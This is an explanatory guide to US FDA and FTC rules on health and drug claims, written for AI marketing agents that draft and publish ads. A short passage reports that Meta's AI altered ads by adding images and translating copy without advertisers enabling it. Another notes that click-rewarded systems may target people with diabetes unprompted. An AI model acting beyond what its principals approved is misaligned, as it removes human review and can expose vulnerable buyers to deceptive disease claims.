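# How AI marketing agents should handle health and drug claims

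## What counts as a regulated health claim and who enforces the rules

A health claim is anything in a product's marketing that leads buyers to believe the product treats an illness, improves the way the body works or is safe to take. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do most of the policing of these claims. The FDA approves drugs and regulates how companies label them, while the FTC pursues deceptive advertising of nearly every kind. Neither agency exempts advertisements on the grounds that software wrote them.

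Software now writes many advertisements that make health claims. A marketing agent is an AI system that writes advertisements and may also choose audiences, run tests or publish. If the owner of a small supplement brand tells one to "say our capsules reverse diabetes," the agent can turn this into a headline, a video script and dozens of variants within minutes.

The buyer has the most to lose, because someone with diabetes who believes the headline may give up a medicine that works. Cara Welch, then acting head of the FDA's supplement office, described this danger in 2021, when the FDA urged consumers to avoid a group of diabetes supplements. The two agencies had written jointly to ten sellers. More than 34 million Americans had diabetes, according to the FDA (2021).

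For the advertiser, the sentence changes the legal status of the capsules. A product is a drug if its seller intends it to treat a disease, and the FDA infers that intent from the seller's own claims. In a May 2026 warning letter, *Meta Labs Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2026), the FDA applied this reasoning to a supplement named "Diabetic Advantage", sold by a Georgia company unconnected with the owner of Facebook. The FDA classed the product as an unapproved new drug, even though the label passages it quoted, such as "Supports: Glucose management", contain no verb as strong as "reverse". In the letter, which also covered manufacturing faults, the FDA warned of possible seizure and an injunction.

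The law gives less guidance on the liability of the agent's maker. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* warns that anyone who takes part in deceptive marketing may be liable. It lists advertising agencies, retailers and infomercial producers among the FTC's past targets, but no AI developers. However courts rule on developers' liability, a flaw in an agent that thousands of sellers use will affect thousands of campaigns.

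### What marketing agents do and who instructs them

The simplest agents draft copy for a person to edit, but current products do more. Amazon's Ads Agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as analyzing a campaign's performance and generating new material for it. Amazon Ads promises in *Ads Agent* that advertisers can review and approve changes before they take effect. Amazon's Creative Agent uses specialized video, audio and image models to produce a finished advertisement. Digiday describes checks for misleading claims during this process and the advertiser's approval at the end.

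Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated more of the decisions. Advertisers who use its Advantage+ tools supply an objective, a budget, a country and some assets, and the system determines who sees which version, where and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). With the "end-to-end" suite that Meta announced in June 2026, advertisers provide only context and guidance, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). In October, Meta said it was letting its business assistant generate creative elements, update targeting and change budgets (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

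Advertisers can also lose human review without choosing to. In October 2026 the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta advertisements that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on a generative feature. The agency Exverus said that Meta's AI had translated copy and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes both cases and new Meta terms that, as the trade magazine Adweek interprets them, make advertisers solely responsible for such changes. If the AI added a picture of a glucose meter to a supplement advertisement, that picture could be enough to create a disease claim, meaning a claim to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease.

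Up to three parties shape what an agent writes. The developer trains the underlying model and sets its general rules. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and gives it standing instructions, such as a brand's tone or a list of banned words. The user types the individual requests. Amazon says Creative Agent runs on models including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, so a vitamin seller who opens it is the user of an agent that Amazon operates and Anthropic partly developed. If the same seller built an agent in-house on Claude, the seller would be the operator and its staff the users. For the diabetes request, the duty to hold evidence falls on the advertiser, who is the user in the first arrangement and the operator in the second.

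### Claims, evidence and misbranding

An express claim is a claim the advertiser states outright, such as "Our capsules reverse diabetes" or "90% of cardiologists regularly take this vitamin."

An implied claim is one that a reasonable consumer takes from an ad's words, images or context without anyone stating it. According to the FTC staff guidance it is adapted from, the cardiologist line probably also conveys a benefit for the heart. The advertiser must be able to support both claims. A plot can also imply a claim. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes a seven-minute AI-made cartoon for herbal supplements, built on an antisemitic premise, in which a landscaper learns that the elderly residents of an estate eat aged garlic and starts his aging father on it. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the product prolongs life, whether or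 not a character says so.

Net impression is the message a reasonable consumer takes from the whole advertisement, including the product's name, charts and pictures. FTC staff give the example of a herbal supplement called "Cold Away", advertised for "a healthy nose and throat" in winter beside pictures of people sneezing. Most consumers would gather that it prevents colds. The law firm Manatt notes in *Promotional Regulation and Enforcement* that an advertiser can break the rule without saying anything literally false or meaning to deceive.

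Accurate on-screen text may not keep an advertisement from misleading viewers. In 2025 the FDA objected to television advertisements for Austedo XR, a treatment for the uncontrolled movements of tardive dyskinesia, because the actors showed no obvious symptoms after treatment. On-screen text gave a trial result of a 33% improvement in movement, compared with 14% on placebo. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA posts more than 100 warning and untitled letters in ad crackdown* that the agency held viewers would still expect their symptoms to vanish almost completely. An agent that checked the script for accuracy but not the footage would have missed this problem.

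Under the FTC's guidance, an advertiser must have support for each way consumers could reasonably read an advertisement. The FTC judges meaning from the standpoint of the intended audience, and its staff mention terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. An agent that also picks audiences can therefore change a claim by changing who sees it. For example, "Feel like yourself again" is vague to a general audience but much less so to people who have been searching for chemotherapy.

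Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold before making an objective claim. A seller who advertises "lowers blood sugar by 20%" in March and commissions the first trial in April broke the rule in March, even if the trial succeeds. For health claims, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence. A disclaimer does not substitute for that evidence. Buntz (2026) reported in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that the website of MEDVi, a telehealth company the FDA had already warned, carries a notice that some material may be AI-generated and that the company does not vouch for its accuracy.

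A drug or other product is misbranded when its labeling, or in some cases its advertising, breaks federal rules. The supplement "Diabetic Advantage" is an example. A drug must carry directions that a layperson can follow safely, and the FDA reasoned that nobody can write such directions for a disease that needs a practitioner's supervision. The claims that made the supplement an unapproved drug therefore also made it misbranded. A company can also misbrand an approved prescription drug if its advertising misleads people about the drug's risks.

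### Which agency is responsible for what

The FDA and the FTC divided the work in a 1971 *Memorandum of Understanding*. The FDA took primary responsibility for all labeling and for prescription drug advertising, and the FTC took primary responsibility for the truth of other advertising of foods, drugs, devices and cosmetics. According to JD Supra's *Don't Forget About FTC Compliance*, the FDA also oversees advertising of restricted medical devices, whose sale or use it limits, for instance to a practitioner's order.

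| Product | Labeling | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | FDA | FDA |
| Over-the-counter drugs | FDA | FTC |
| Dietary supplements and other foods | FDA | FTC |
| Restricted medical devices | FDA | FDA |
| Other medical devices | FDA | FTC |
| Cosmetics | FDA | FTC |

The division in the table is less clear in practice. Labeling includes package inserts and promotional material at the point of sale, and the FDA treats a seller's website as labeling too. For a May 2026 letter, *GLPro* (2026), the agency reviewed four web addresses connected with two "Blood Sugar Support" products and found that the seller was promoting them for diabetes. It advised the firm to review its social media accounts, customer testimonials and metatags, the descriptions in a page's code that search engines read. An agent that writes a product page and its search keywords may therefore be writing labeling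 and advertising at once, and both the FDA and the FTC can object. The 1971 memorandum reserves parallel proceedings for "highly unusual situations", but both agencies issued the diabetes letters of 2021.

FDA law divides products and claims into categories, each with its own rules. For every health-related product, the FTC asks what claims consumers take from the advertisement and whether the evidence supports them. A phrase that is acceptable on a supplement label is therefore not automatically acceptable in an advertisement.

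GAO's *Memory Supplements* (2017) found that neither agency generally approves supplement claims before they reach the market, so officials usually won't catch the agent's mistake before buyers see it. Afterwards, the FTC can obtain orders against the claims, corrective advertising, refunds and civil penalties. In the worst cases, it has asked courts to ban people from certain kinds of marketing. It has settled or won more than 200 cases over health-related products since 1998.

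State attorneys general enforce state consumer-protection laws, which also cover false health claims. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The advertising industry regulates itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD). In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), an NAD vice president points out that an AI persona cannot have used the product it praises.

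### The FDA's letters and the scale of enforcement

When the FDA contacts a company about a claim, it usually does so by letter. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the agency sent 303 warning letters about drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines), up 59% from 190 the year before. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) analyzes 302 of them, leaving out one about a device. Reviews of websites, labeling or promotional communications led to 143 of these letters, more than the 135 that followed inspections. The year before, such reviews led to 27% of the letters, or about 51, so the number of letters resulting from them nearly tripled.

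These figures do not measure false advertising alone. Among the letters that did not follow an inspection, 58 went to telehealth platforms selling compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix and the FDA has not approved, and 73 went to sellers of other unapproved products. Only 11 came specifically from a review of promotional materials. Ten of those concerned prescription products, mostly because the materials described benefits without enough information about risks. The capsule seller could still receive a letter for selling an unapproved product, because the diabetes claim would make the capsules an unapproved drug. The FDA posted 25 more letters to telehealth companies in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

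The FDA sends warning letters for violations "of regulatory significance", which its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes as those that may lead to enforcement action if the firm does not correct them promptly and adequately. The letter is informal and advisory. It does not commit the agency to act, and the FDA does not regard it as a final decision that a firm can challenge in court. The agency usually asks for a reply within 15 working days.

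An untitled letter is the milder kind. The FDA uses it for violations that may fall below that threshold, and asks for correction without warning of enforcement action, as the agency explains in *Issuance of Untitled Letters*. It also requests, rather than requires, a reply within a reasonable time, according to the manual as quoted by FDA Law Blog. Large companies receive these letters too. When the agency published its advertising letters in September 2025, the 40 untitled ones included five to AstraZeneca and four to Novartis, Al-Faruque reported.

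The FDA sent GLPro a different kind of letter, an "online advisory letter". It gave the firm 30 days to correct its claims, after which the agency would post the firm's name and the letter on a public page about products illegally marketed for serious diseases.

The FDA may take enforcement action without first sending a warning letter when a violation is repeated, flagrant or reasonably likely to injure someone. A claim that persuades people to stop taking insulin could plausibly meet the last condition. Deleting a claim quickly may not prevent a letter, because under the manual, staff deciding whether to send one should consider how easily a seller can put the claim back on its website. Once a warning letter has gone out, the FDA closes the matter only after verifying that the firm has made the corrections, usually by inspecting it again.

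## Identifying the product and the claim being made

Before a marketing agent writes about a health product, it has to establish the product's legal category and what the requested words would lead people to believe. It should identify the product first, because the same words can be lawful for one product and unlawful for another. "Relieves headache pain" is an ordinary claim for ibuprofen. *Understanding Dietary Supplement Claims* (2021), from CHPA, the trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines and supplements, lists the same phrase among those a supplement seller may not use.

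### Establishing the product's category

An agent can usually classify a product once it knows the product's form, its active ingredients, how people use it, and whether it needs a prescription or has FDA approval. A photograph of the full label shows most of this information.

A prescription drug, unlike an over-the-counter drug, needs a practitioner's order. Many over-the-counter drugs reach the market without individual approval by following an FDA monograph, which sets out the permitted ingredients, doses and uses. Compounded drugs are a separate category because they are unapproved. A dietary supplement supplies an ingredient such as a vitamin, mineral, herb or amino acid, and people must swallow it, so a patch or cream cannot be one. Most other things that people eat or drink are conventional foods. A device, such as a nasal strip or a glucose meter, works mainly by physical rather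 than chemical means. A cosmetic cleans the body or changes how it looks.

It can be hard to tell whether a powder or drink is a supplement or a conventional food, and sellers sometimes have to defend their classification in court. *California supplement labeling exemption offers relief, but legal risks remain* (Stern, 2026) describes this risk under a California law that exempts supplements, but not other foods, from new date-labeling rules.

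A product also cannot be a supplement if it contains a substance that the FDA approved as a drug before anyone sold that substance as a supplement or food, unless the agency makes an exception by regulation. The FDA proposed its first such exception in November 2026, for N-acetylcysteine (NAC), according to *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate* (Stern, 2026). Semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic, has no exception, so a capsule containing it could not be a supplement even if it were labeled as one.

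For injectable weight-loss drugs, the agent needs to know whether the FDA approved the product, a pharmacy compounded it, or neither. *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA published more warning letters about unapproved versions in April 2026. A National Drug Code number doesn't show that a product is approved, because companies get these numbers by listing the product. In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA found that two of a Michigan company's products were unapproved and asked for the codes of the drugs the company had discontinued.

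### How a sentence can turn a product into a drug

A product's category depends on the seller's intended use as well as the product's contents, and that use can make it a drug, as with the diabetes capsules. Intended use means "objective intent", which regulators infer from outward evidence rather than private thoughts. The federal rule for devices, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), gives labeling claims, advertising, and oral or written statements as examples of such evidence. It also mentions the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution. The law firm King & Spalding describes the 2021 changes to the drug and device rules as almost identical.

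Until 2021, the FDA's rule on intended use stated that a company's expressions determined its intent. The rule now states that they "may" show it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) concludes that the FDA no longer needs a promotional claim to establish intended use. A seller's request that an AI agent "say our capsules reverse diabetes" is itself a written statement by the seller. Even if the agent published something milder, the FDA could cite the request as evidence if it obtained the record.

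A retailer can also change the intended use of a product somebody else made. Suppose a manufacturer sells nasal strips for snoring, and a shop's agent advertises them for sleep apnea. Under the device rule, the shop must then supply adequate labeling for the new use, even if the manufacturer worded its own claims carefully.

A single word on a label may be enough to count as a drug claim. The FDA's evidence against one of Purolea's products was the word "SHINGLES" on its label. Purolea had labeled the product homeopathic, but the FDA pointed out that homeopathic drugs are not exempt from the approval rules.

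Cosmetics need particular care because the legal definition of a drug also covers products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. Sellers of foods and supplements can make some claims of this kind, but sellers of cosmetics can't make any. Advertising that a face cream "boosts collagen production" would therefore make the cream a drug, while the seller of a collagen powder might be able to use the phrase lawfully.

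In practice, the claim sometimes matters more to the FDA than the ingredient. Lawyers at Haynes Boone reviewed the agency's April 2026 policy on CBD, a compound from hemp, and judged that foods and supplements containing CBD faced little risk of enforcement unless sellers made disease claims (*FDA Grants Limited Enforcement Discretion for CBD in Dietary Supplements*).

### What a supplement seller may claim

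A structure/function claim describes a supplement's effect on the normal structure or working of the body, for example "calcium builds strong bones". FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) explains the conditions for making one. The seller does not need the FDA's permission, but must already have evidence for the claim, notify the FDA within 30 days of first marketing the product with it, and add a disclaimer. The same conditions apply to claims about general well-being and about nutrient deficiency diseases, such as vitamin C for scurvy.

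The notice contains the text of the claim, the ingredient and the brand name. According to the Natural Products Association's *Structure/function and related claims for dietary supplements*, the person who signs it must also certify that the company has evidence. This requirement is hard to meet when an agent produces thirty versions of a product page overnight, because some versions may make new claims and the signer has to know about each one to certify it. Sending the notice does not earn the FDA's endorsement, and FTC staff warn advertisers against implying that it does.

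A supplement seller may not make a disease claim without prior FDA review. 21 CFR 101.93(g) defines disease to include both damage that stops part of the body from working properly and conditions that lead to such damage, like high blood pressure. It also gives ten criteria for recognizing a disease claim. The examples below come from the FDA's guide.

1. The claim names a disease or describes one. "Relieves crushing chest pain" describes angina.
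2. It refers to characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease, in technical or everyday language. "Reduces cholesterol" does so. "Improves absentmindedness" does not, unless the context points to a disease such as Alzheimer's.
3. It concerns an abnormal condition that comes with a natural state, such as aging or menopause, and that is either uncommon or capable of causing lasting harm. A seller may mention mild memory loss in old age but not dementia.
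4. The product's name, ingredients, pictures or cited publications imply an effect on disease.
5. It places the product in a class of disease treatments, such as antibiotics or antidepressants.
6. It presents the product as a substitute for a disease treatment, or as having fewer side effects than one.
7. It promises to make a disease treatment work better.
8. It gives the product a role in fighting disease. "Supports the body's antiviral capabilities" fails this test, while "supports the immune system" passes because the immune system has other functions too.
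9. It promises to prevent or treat a side effect of a disease treatment, where the side effect is itself a disease. A seller may still offer to replace a nutrient that a drug depletes.
10. It suggests an effect on disease in some other way.

The FDA acknowledges that it cannot always clearly separate disease claims from other claims. No single word determines the category, and even mild verbs such as "support" and "maintain" can imply a disease claim in some contexts. A seller can sometimes remove that implication by being more specific. For example, the FDA accepts "maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range", and an agent could reasonably try similar wording for blood sugar.

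One lawful way to mention a disease without selling a drug is to make a "health claim." The FDA uses this term more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a statement that links a substance in a food or supplement to a lower risk of a disease. It authorizes such a claim when significant scientific agreement supports it, as with calcium and osteoporosis. The FTC presumes that advertisers have adequate support for claims that meet this standard.

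When the evidence is weaker, the FDA may decline to object to a qualified health claim, which must disclose that weakness. FTC staff give the example of a nutritional shake for which the FDA would tolerate only a statement that the link with heart disease is "uncertain". The seller's banner reads "Meets FDA Qualified Health Claim". This makes a poor assessment sound like an award, and FTC staff consider it deceptive. An agent should therefore copy the qualification along with the claim. Neither kind of health claim would help the owner of the diabetes capsules, since both concern the risk of getting a disease, not its treatment.

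### Where the disclaimer has to appear

Federal law sets the wording of the supplement disclaimer: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." Lawyers call it the DSHEA disclaimer, after the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. It must be prominent, in bold type, and either next to the claim or linked to it by a symbol, usually an asterisk.

The regulation also requires the disclaimer on every panel of the label that carries a structure/function claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), dated December 11, the FDA announced that it did not intend to enforce this requirement, had "rarely, if ever" done so before, and would probably propose removing it. Sellers must still print the disclaimer on the label and link every claim to it.

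The FDA appears not to have proposed the amendment by early December 2026, so plaintiffs' lawyers can still use the regulation's old wording. The Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), a supplement trade association, petitioned the agency in May to change the rule quickly and to declare that private lawsuits over the panel requirement cannot proceed. It cited several rulings in its favor, including *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that an asterisk alone puts shoppers on notice that a statement has qualifications. The petition also acknowledges that when the FDA issued the rule in 1997, it wrote of putting the disclaimer in the "same field of vision" as the claim, which makes the association's reading of the rule harder to defend.

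Websites are the harder case for a marketing agent. Hogan Lovells' *FDA notifies industry of enforcement discretion regarding DSHEA disclaimer* notes that the FDA's letter does not address them. A site that sells supplements counts as labeling, and the regulation requires the disclaimer on each page of labeling that carries a structure/function claim. Even the trade association's proposed amendment would keep that requirement for pamphlets and catalogs. The cautious course is to put the full disclaimer on every web page that carries such a claim and link each claim to it. The law does not require the disclaimer in advertising that is not also labeling, such as a radio spot.

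### Listing the claims in a request

Once the agent knows the category, it should write down every claim the advertisement would make. A short sentence may contain several. If a seller asks for "Doctor-formulated support for healthy blood sugar, without the side effects of metformin", the express claims are that a doctor formulated the product, that it supports healthy blood sugar, and that it lacks metformin's side effects.

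The comparison with metformin, a diabetes drug, adds the implied claim that the supplement treats diabetes, and perhaps that it works as well as the drug. Under the sixth criterion, the comparison alone makes this a disease claim. Many readers would also conclude that the supplement has no significant side effects, which is how FTC staff interpret a similar line about a herbal pain remedy. The seller would need evidence for all of these claims (the next section explains what kind), but couldn't use the sentence for a supplement anyway because it makes a disease claim.

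Product names often imply more than the copy does. The FDA treats "CarpalHealth" as a claim about carpal tunnel syndrome, and "CircuCure" as one about circulatory disorders. "Soothing Sleep" could refer to insomnia, which is a disease, unless the labeling makes clear that it means occasional sleeplessness. If the brand name makes a disease claim, the agent cannot fix the problem by rewriting the headline.

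Pictures need the same attention as words because they can also imply claims. The FDA usually treats a heart symbol or an EKG tracing as an implied disease claim, though it accepts pictures of healthy organs. FTC staff describe an advertisement for an ointment that "maintains joint health and mobility", with one photograph of an elderly woman using a walker and a second of her dancing with her husband. Most viewers would conclude that the ointment dramatically improves arthritis. In another staff example, white coats and microscopes suggest that clinical research has proved a weight-loss product effective.

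Citations can imply a claim too. A supplement seller may cite a study with a disease in its title if the study supports a lawful claim and the citation isn't too prominent. Putting that title on the front of the package would probably make it a disease claim. FTC staff give the hypothetical example of a book called "The Miracle Cancer Cure", whose author has no connection with any seller. A company that quotes the title to promote its herb becomes responsible for the claim, even if the book is two clicks away from the company's own site. An agent that searches the web and adds "learn more" links could therefore make a company responsible for claims in the linked material.

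Audience targeting can also turn a lawful supplement claim into a disease claim. The supplement trade association CHPA accepts "supports immune health" but rejects "Helps maintain a healthy blood sugar level for people with diabetes". Without its last four words, the second phrase looks much like an ordinary structure/function claim. An agent that showed the shorter version only to people who had searched for diabetes drugs would in effect restore the reference to diabetes. The FDA could argue that such targeting is evidence of the product's intended use. A system rewarded for clicks may target this audience without being instructed to.

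Even a true, well-supported claim can imply a false one, as the FTC staff's example of nasal strips shows. A company advertises that wearing its strips at night makes snoring quieter. It has good evidence for this, but none that the strips treat sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Snoring is a primary symptom of the disorder, which can be life-threatening, so a reader who has it might buy the strips instead of seeing a doctor.

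FTC staff consider the advertisement deceptive unless the company adequately discloses that the strips are not for sleep apnea. A statement right next to the snoring claim, in the same size of type, would probably be enough, but fine print at the bottom would not. King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* observes that the implied claim seems to arise simply because snoring is a primary symptom of sleep apnea. When a request mentions a symptom, the agent should check which serious diseases share it. It needs some judgment, since almost any symptom can have a serious cause, and a mention of tiredness after a long week does not call for a warning about leukemia.

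### Worked examples

The table applies both steps to eight requests. Its second column gives the category after taking the requested sentence into account. The criteria come from the FDA's list for supplements.

| Request and product | Category | Claims conveyed | Rule engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports healthy blood sugar" (herbal capsule) | Supplement | Helps keep normal blood sugar normal. Beside a picture of a glucose meter, it also implies an effect on diabetes. | Structure/function claim if the context concerns healthy people. Needs evidence, notice and the disclaimer. |
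| "Lowers A1C" (same capsule) | Unapproved drug | Improves the blood test that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and so treats diabetes. | Criterion 2, signs and symptoms |
| "Drug-free Ozempic" (same capsule) | Unapproved drug | Does what Ozempic does, and is safer because it contains no drug. | Criterion 6, substitute for a treatment |
| "Relieves headache pain" (ibuprofen) | Over-the-counter drug | Relieves ordinary headaches. | Lawful if it matches the uses on the drug's label |
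| "Boosts collagen production" (face cream) | Unapproved drug | Changes how the skin works, not just how it looks. | Definition of a drug |
| "Quiets your snoring" (nasal strips) | Device | Reduces noise, and may treat sleep apnea. | FTC law on deception. Needs a disclosure beside the claim. |
| "May reduce the risk of heart disease" (plain oatmeal) | Food | Eating oatmeal makes heart disease less likely. | Authorized health claim, if the food and the full wording meet the FDA's conditions |
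| "Same as Wegovy at half the price" (semaglutide mixed by a pharmacy) | Compounded drug | The FDA has approved this product or found it equivalent to the brand. | Misbranding through misleading promotion |

Calling a supplement "drug-free Ozempic" compares it with a treatment for type 2 diabetes, even if the seller means only weight loss. The FDA allows supplement sellers to compare a product with a drug that isn't for a disease, but Ozempic is for a disease, so this exception does not apply. To satisfy the FTC, the seller would also need evidence for the implied diabetes claim, even if they didn't intend to make it.

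"Supports healthy blood sugar" is the most uncertain entry because neither the agent nor a reviewer can classify it from the headline alone. The FDA objected to similarly mild wording from the sellers of "Diabetic Advantage" and GLPro, where the context pointed to diabetes.

### How classification fails

Missing product facts are an obvious cause of error. If a user asks for a headline for "our joint relief cream", the cream might contain menthol and be an over-the-counter drug, or it might be a moisturizer, in which case the word "relief" would make it an unapproved drug. An agent that guesses will write fluent copy whether or not the guess is right.

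Users may not know which facts matter. Purolea's owner had used AI agents to write manufacturing procedures. When FDA investigators told her that she had skipped a legally required check of her production process, she replied that the agent had never told her about it. The FDA held the company responsible for reviewing what the AI produced. A seller who has never heard of intended use is likewise unlikely to mention it unprompted. A marketing agent should ask for the missing facts and wait to categorize the product until it has them.

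Keyword filters miss some disease claims and block some lawful text. A filter that blocks "treat", "cure" and "prevent" would let through "lowers A1C", the name "CarpalHealth" and an EKG tracing. It would also block the supplement disclaimer, which contains all three words. It can't use sentence structure to tell a lawful claim from an unlawful one either. The FDA accepts "a good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease". If the seller drops the first three words, the FDA considers the rest a disease claim, because the product now seems to be what prevents disease. A language model that reads the whole advertisement is more likely to detect the difference, but only if the operator gives it the product name, the images and the audience as well as the copy.

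A disclosure can clarify an ambiguous claim, but it cannot fix a deceptive one by contradicting it, though some sellers treat the DSHEA disclaimer as if it could. The FTC staff guidance gives the example of an advertisement that promises a herbal supplement will treat diabetes and prominently displays the disclaimer. Without evidence for the claim, the advertisement is still deceptive. The staff reach a similar result for a smartphone app whose flashing lights supposedly clear acne, even though a notice in equally large type says the app is for entertainment.

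Under FDA rules, the dietary supplement disclaimer accompanies a structure/function claim and does not turn a disease claim into one. If an agent added it to "our capsules reverse diabetes", buyers would read that the capsules reverse diabetes and then that they are not meant to treat any disease. An agent that adds the disclaimer to every draft could lead reviewers to approve more disease claims by mistake, because they may take it as a sign that someone has checked the claim.

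## Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

After listing the claims in an advertisement, a marketing agent has to check each one against the advertiser's evidence. Health claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC staff's Health Products Compliance Guidance, published at the end of 2022, defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. There must also be enough evidence, of high enough quality, to show that the claim is true when considered with the other research on the subject.

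The FTC demands more evidence when buyers cannot judge a claim for themselves. For example, people can't feel whether a capsule has lowered their blood pressure, and someone who sleeps better after taking a pill might have slept better anyway.

An advertiser that claims to have a specific kind of evidence must have that evidence. FTC staff give the example of a product advertised as "proven effective" by "$5 Million in NIH Research", when the National Institutes of Health had paid for research on the ingredient's safety, not its effectiveness. The claim would be deceptive even if the seller had other, good evidence of a benefit.

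### When the FTC expects a randomized trial

FTC staff write that, "as a general matter", an advertiser needs a randomized controlled trial in humans to support a health benefit claim. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to take either the product or something else, usually a placebo. This tends to make the groups similar at the start, so a large enough difference between them at the end is probably due to the product. Ideally, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is taking what. FTC staff set no minimum number of trials, though a second one by independent researchers adds weight.

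The main exception is for observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning them a treatment. The FTC accepts these only when experts in the field regard them as a substitute for a trial and a trial isn't feasible. FTC staff give the example of a supplement for maintaining good vision into old age. Two large studies link its ingredient to better sight in people over 70, biologists can explain the effect, and a trial would take at least ten years. This evidence would be enough if experts agreed and no other research contradicted it, but the seller could not suggest that buyers will see better right away.

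Studies of animals or isolated cells can't support a health claim unless human trials confirm their findings. A customer survey is never enough, even if 75% of users said their memory had improved.

### Matching the study to the advertisement

According to FTC staff, advertisers commonly have valid studies that don't support what they advertise. The agent should compare the product, dose, population and outcome in the study with those in the advertisement.

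A seller's product can differ from the one tested in a trial even when both have the same name. In one staff example, several good trials show that a botanical extract supports the immune system. A seller makes an extract from the same plant by a different method, and its chemical profile is significantly different. The seller shouldn't rely on those trials alone. A difference in dose is easier to check. If the participants took 500 mg a day and the seller's capsule contains 50 mg, the trial is poor evidence for the capsule.

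In another staff example, a tea improved alertness in trials of people whose brains received too little blood. The seller can't use those trials to promise healthy adults the same benefit unless there is a scientific reason to expect it.

A mismatch in outcome may be the hardest for an agent to notice, because the study and the advertisement can use the same word for different things. FTC staff describe an advertisement for brain-training software that shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys. The software improved memory in a trial, but the researchers had tested working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, which is different from remembering where one left something.

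The agent also has to look for studies that contradict the claim. Suppose two six-week trials find that a supplement modestly reduces body fat, while an equally good 12-week trial finds no effect. FTC staff would consider a claim of substantial fat loss unsupported. An agent that searched for "evidence that this supplement reduces fat" and stopped after finding the two favorable trials would approve the claim.

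### The dispute over the standard

Some lawyers who represent the industry argue that the guidance demands more than the law does. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022), published the day after the guidance came out, contrasts it with the FTC's 1998 guidance on supplements, which described human trials as the most reliable evidence but did not require a fixed number or type of study. The firm argues that the FTC has since tried to hold other products to a standard meant for drugs. Kelley Drye represents Quincy Bioscience, which makes the memory supplement Prevagen and was fighting an FTC lawsuit at the time.

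Kelley Drye overstates the change when it says trials are the only evidence the FTC will now accept, since the guidance keeps an exception for observational studies. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) reports that the FTC told an industry event that not all health claims need a trial. The firm is more accurate about the change in tone. Companies reading the 1998 document could expect FTC staff to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but those reading the current one should expect to be asked for a trial.

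The FTC's main scientific reason is that people often improve for reasons unrelated to a product, such as the placebo effect or the natural course of an illness. A control group shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Staff also note that courts were requiring randomized trials for some health claims well before 2022.

In *United States v. Bayer* (2015), the government's expert faulted the evidence for a probiotic because no single study was a randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind trial of the full formulation. The court rejected this opinion because it conflicted with the "longstanding understanding" of the evidence standard, according to Keller and Heckman, another law firm critical of the guidance. FTC staff reply that the case was only about whether Bayer had violated an existing order. A Florida court accepted that distinction when it required a trial for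 weight-loss claims. Kelley Drye counters that Bayer's order defined the evidence standard in the same words as the guidance.

The FTC has a stronger precedent for disease claims. POM Wonderful advertised its pomegranate products as treating or preventing illnesses including heart disease. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's position that such claims need randomized trials, but held that the agency had not justified ordering POM to have at least two trials before making future disease claims. The decision leaves more room for argument about milder claims, such as "supports digestion".

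### The Prevagen case

The legal dispute over Prevagen has lasted nearly ten years. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued its maker, Quincy, in January 2017 over claims that the supplement improves memory. They objected that Quincy relied on post hoc analysis, meaning comparisons that were not part of a study's original plan. A judge dismissed the case that September. According to the consumer group CSPI, the judge found that the agencies had shown that this kind of analysis made a wrong conclusion more likely, but not that Quincy's conclusion was wrong. An appeals court revived the case in 2019. It held that the agencies had adequately alleged that the study's results contradicted the advertising, the trade magazine Vitamin Retailer reported.

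In March 2024 a jury found that Quincy lacked scientific support for all eight statements at issue, but that only two were materially misleading. The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that this distinction is crucial under New York law. The judge still banned all eight and confirmed in December 2024 that the ban applied nationwide, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by the advocacy group TINA.org.

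The appeals court heard Quincy's latest appeal on February 26, 2026, and appears not to have ruled by early December. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) describes the hearing. Quincy argued that the jury had acquitted it over six of the eight statements, so banning them was "punishment without liability". The judges questioned whether "acquitted" was the right word, since the jury had found all eight unsupported. The FTC defended the ban as a way to prevent related violations, and New York asked for another chance to seek money.

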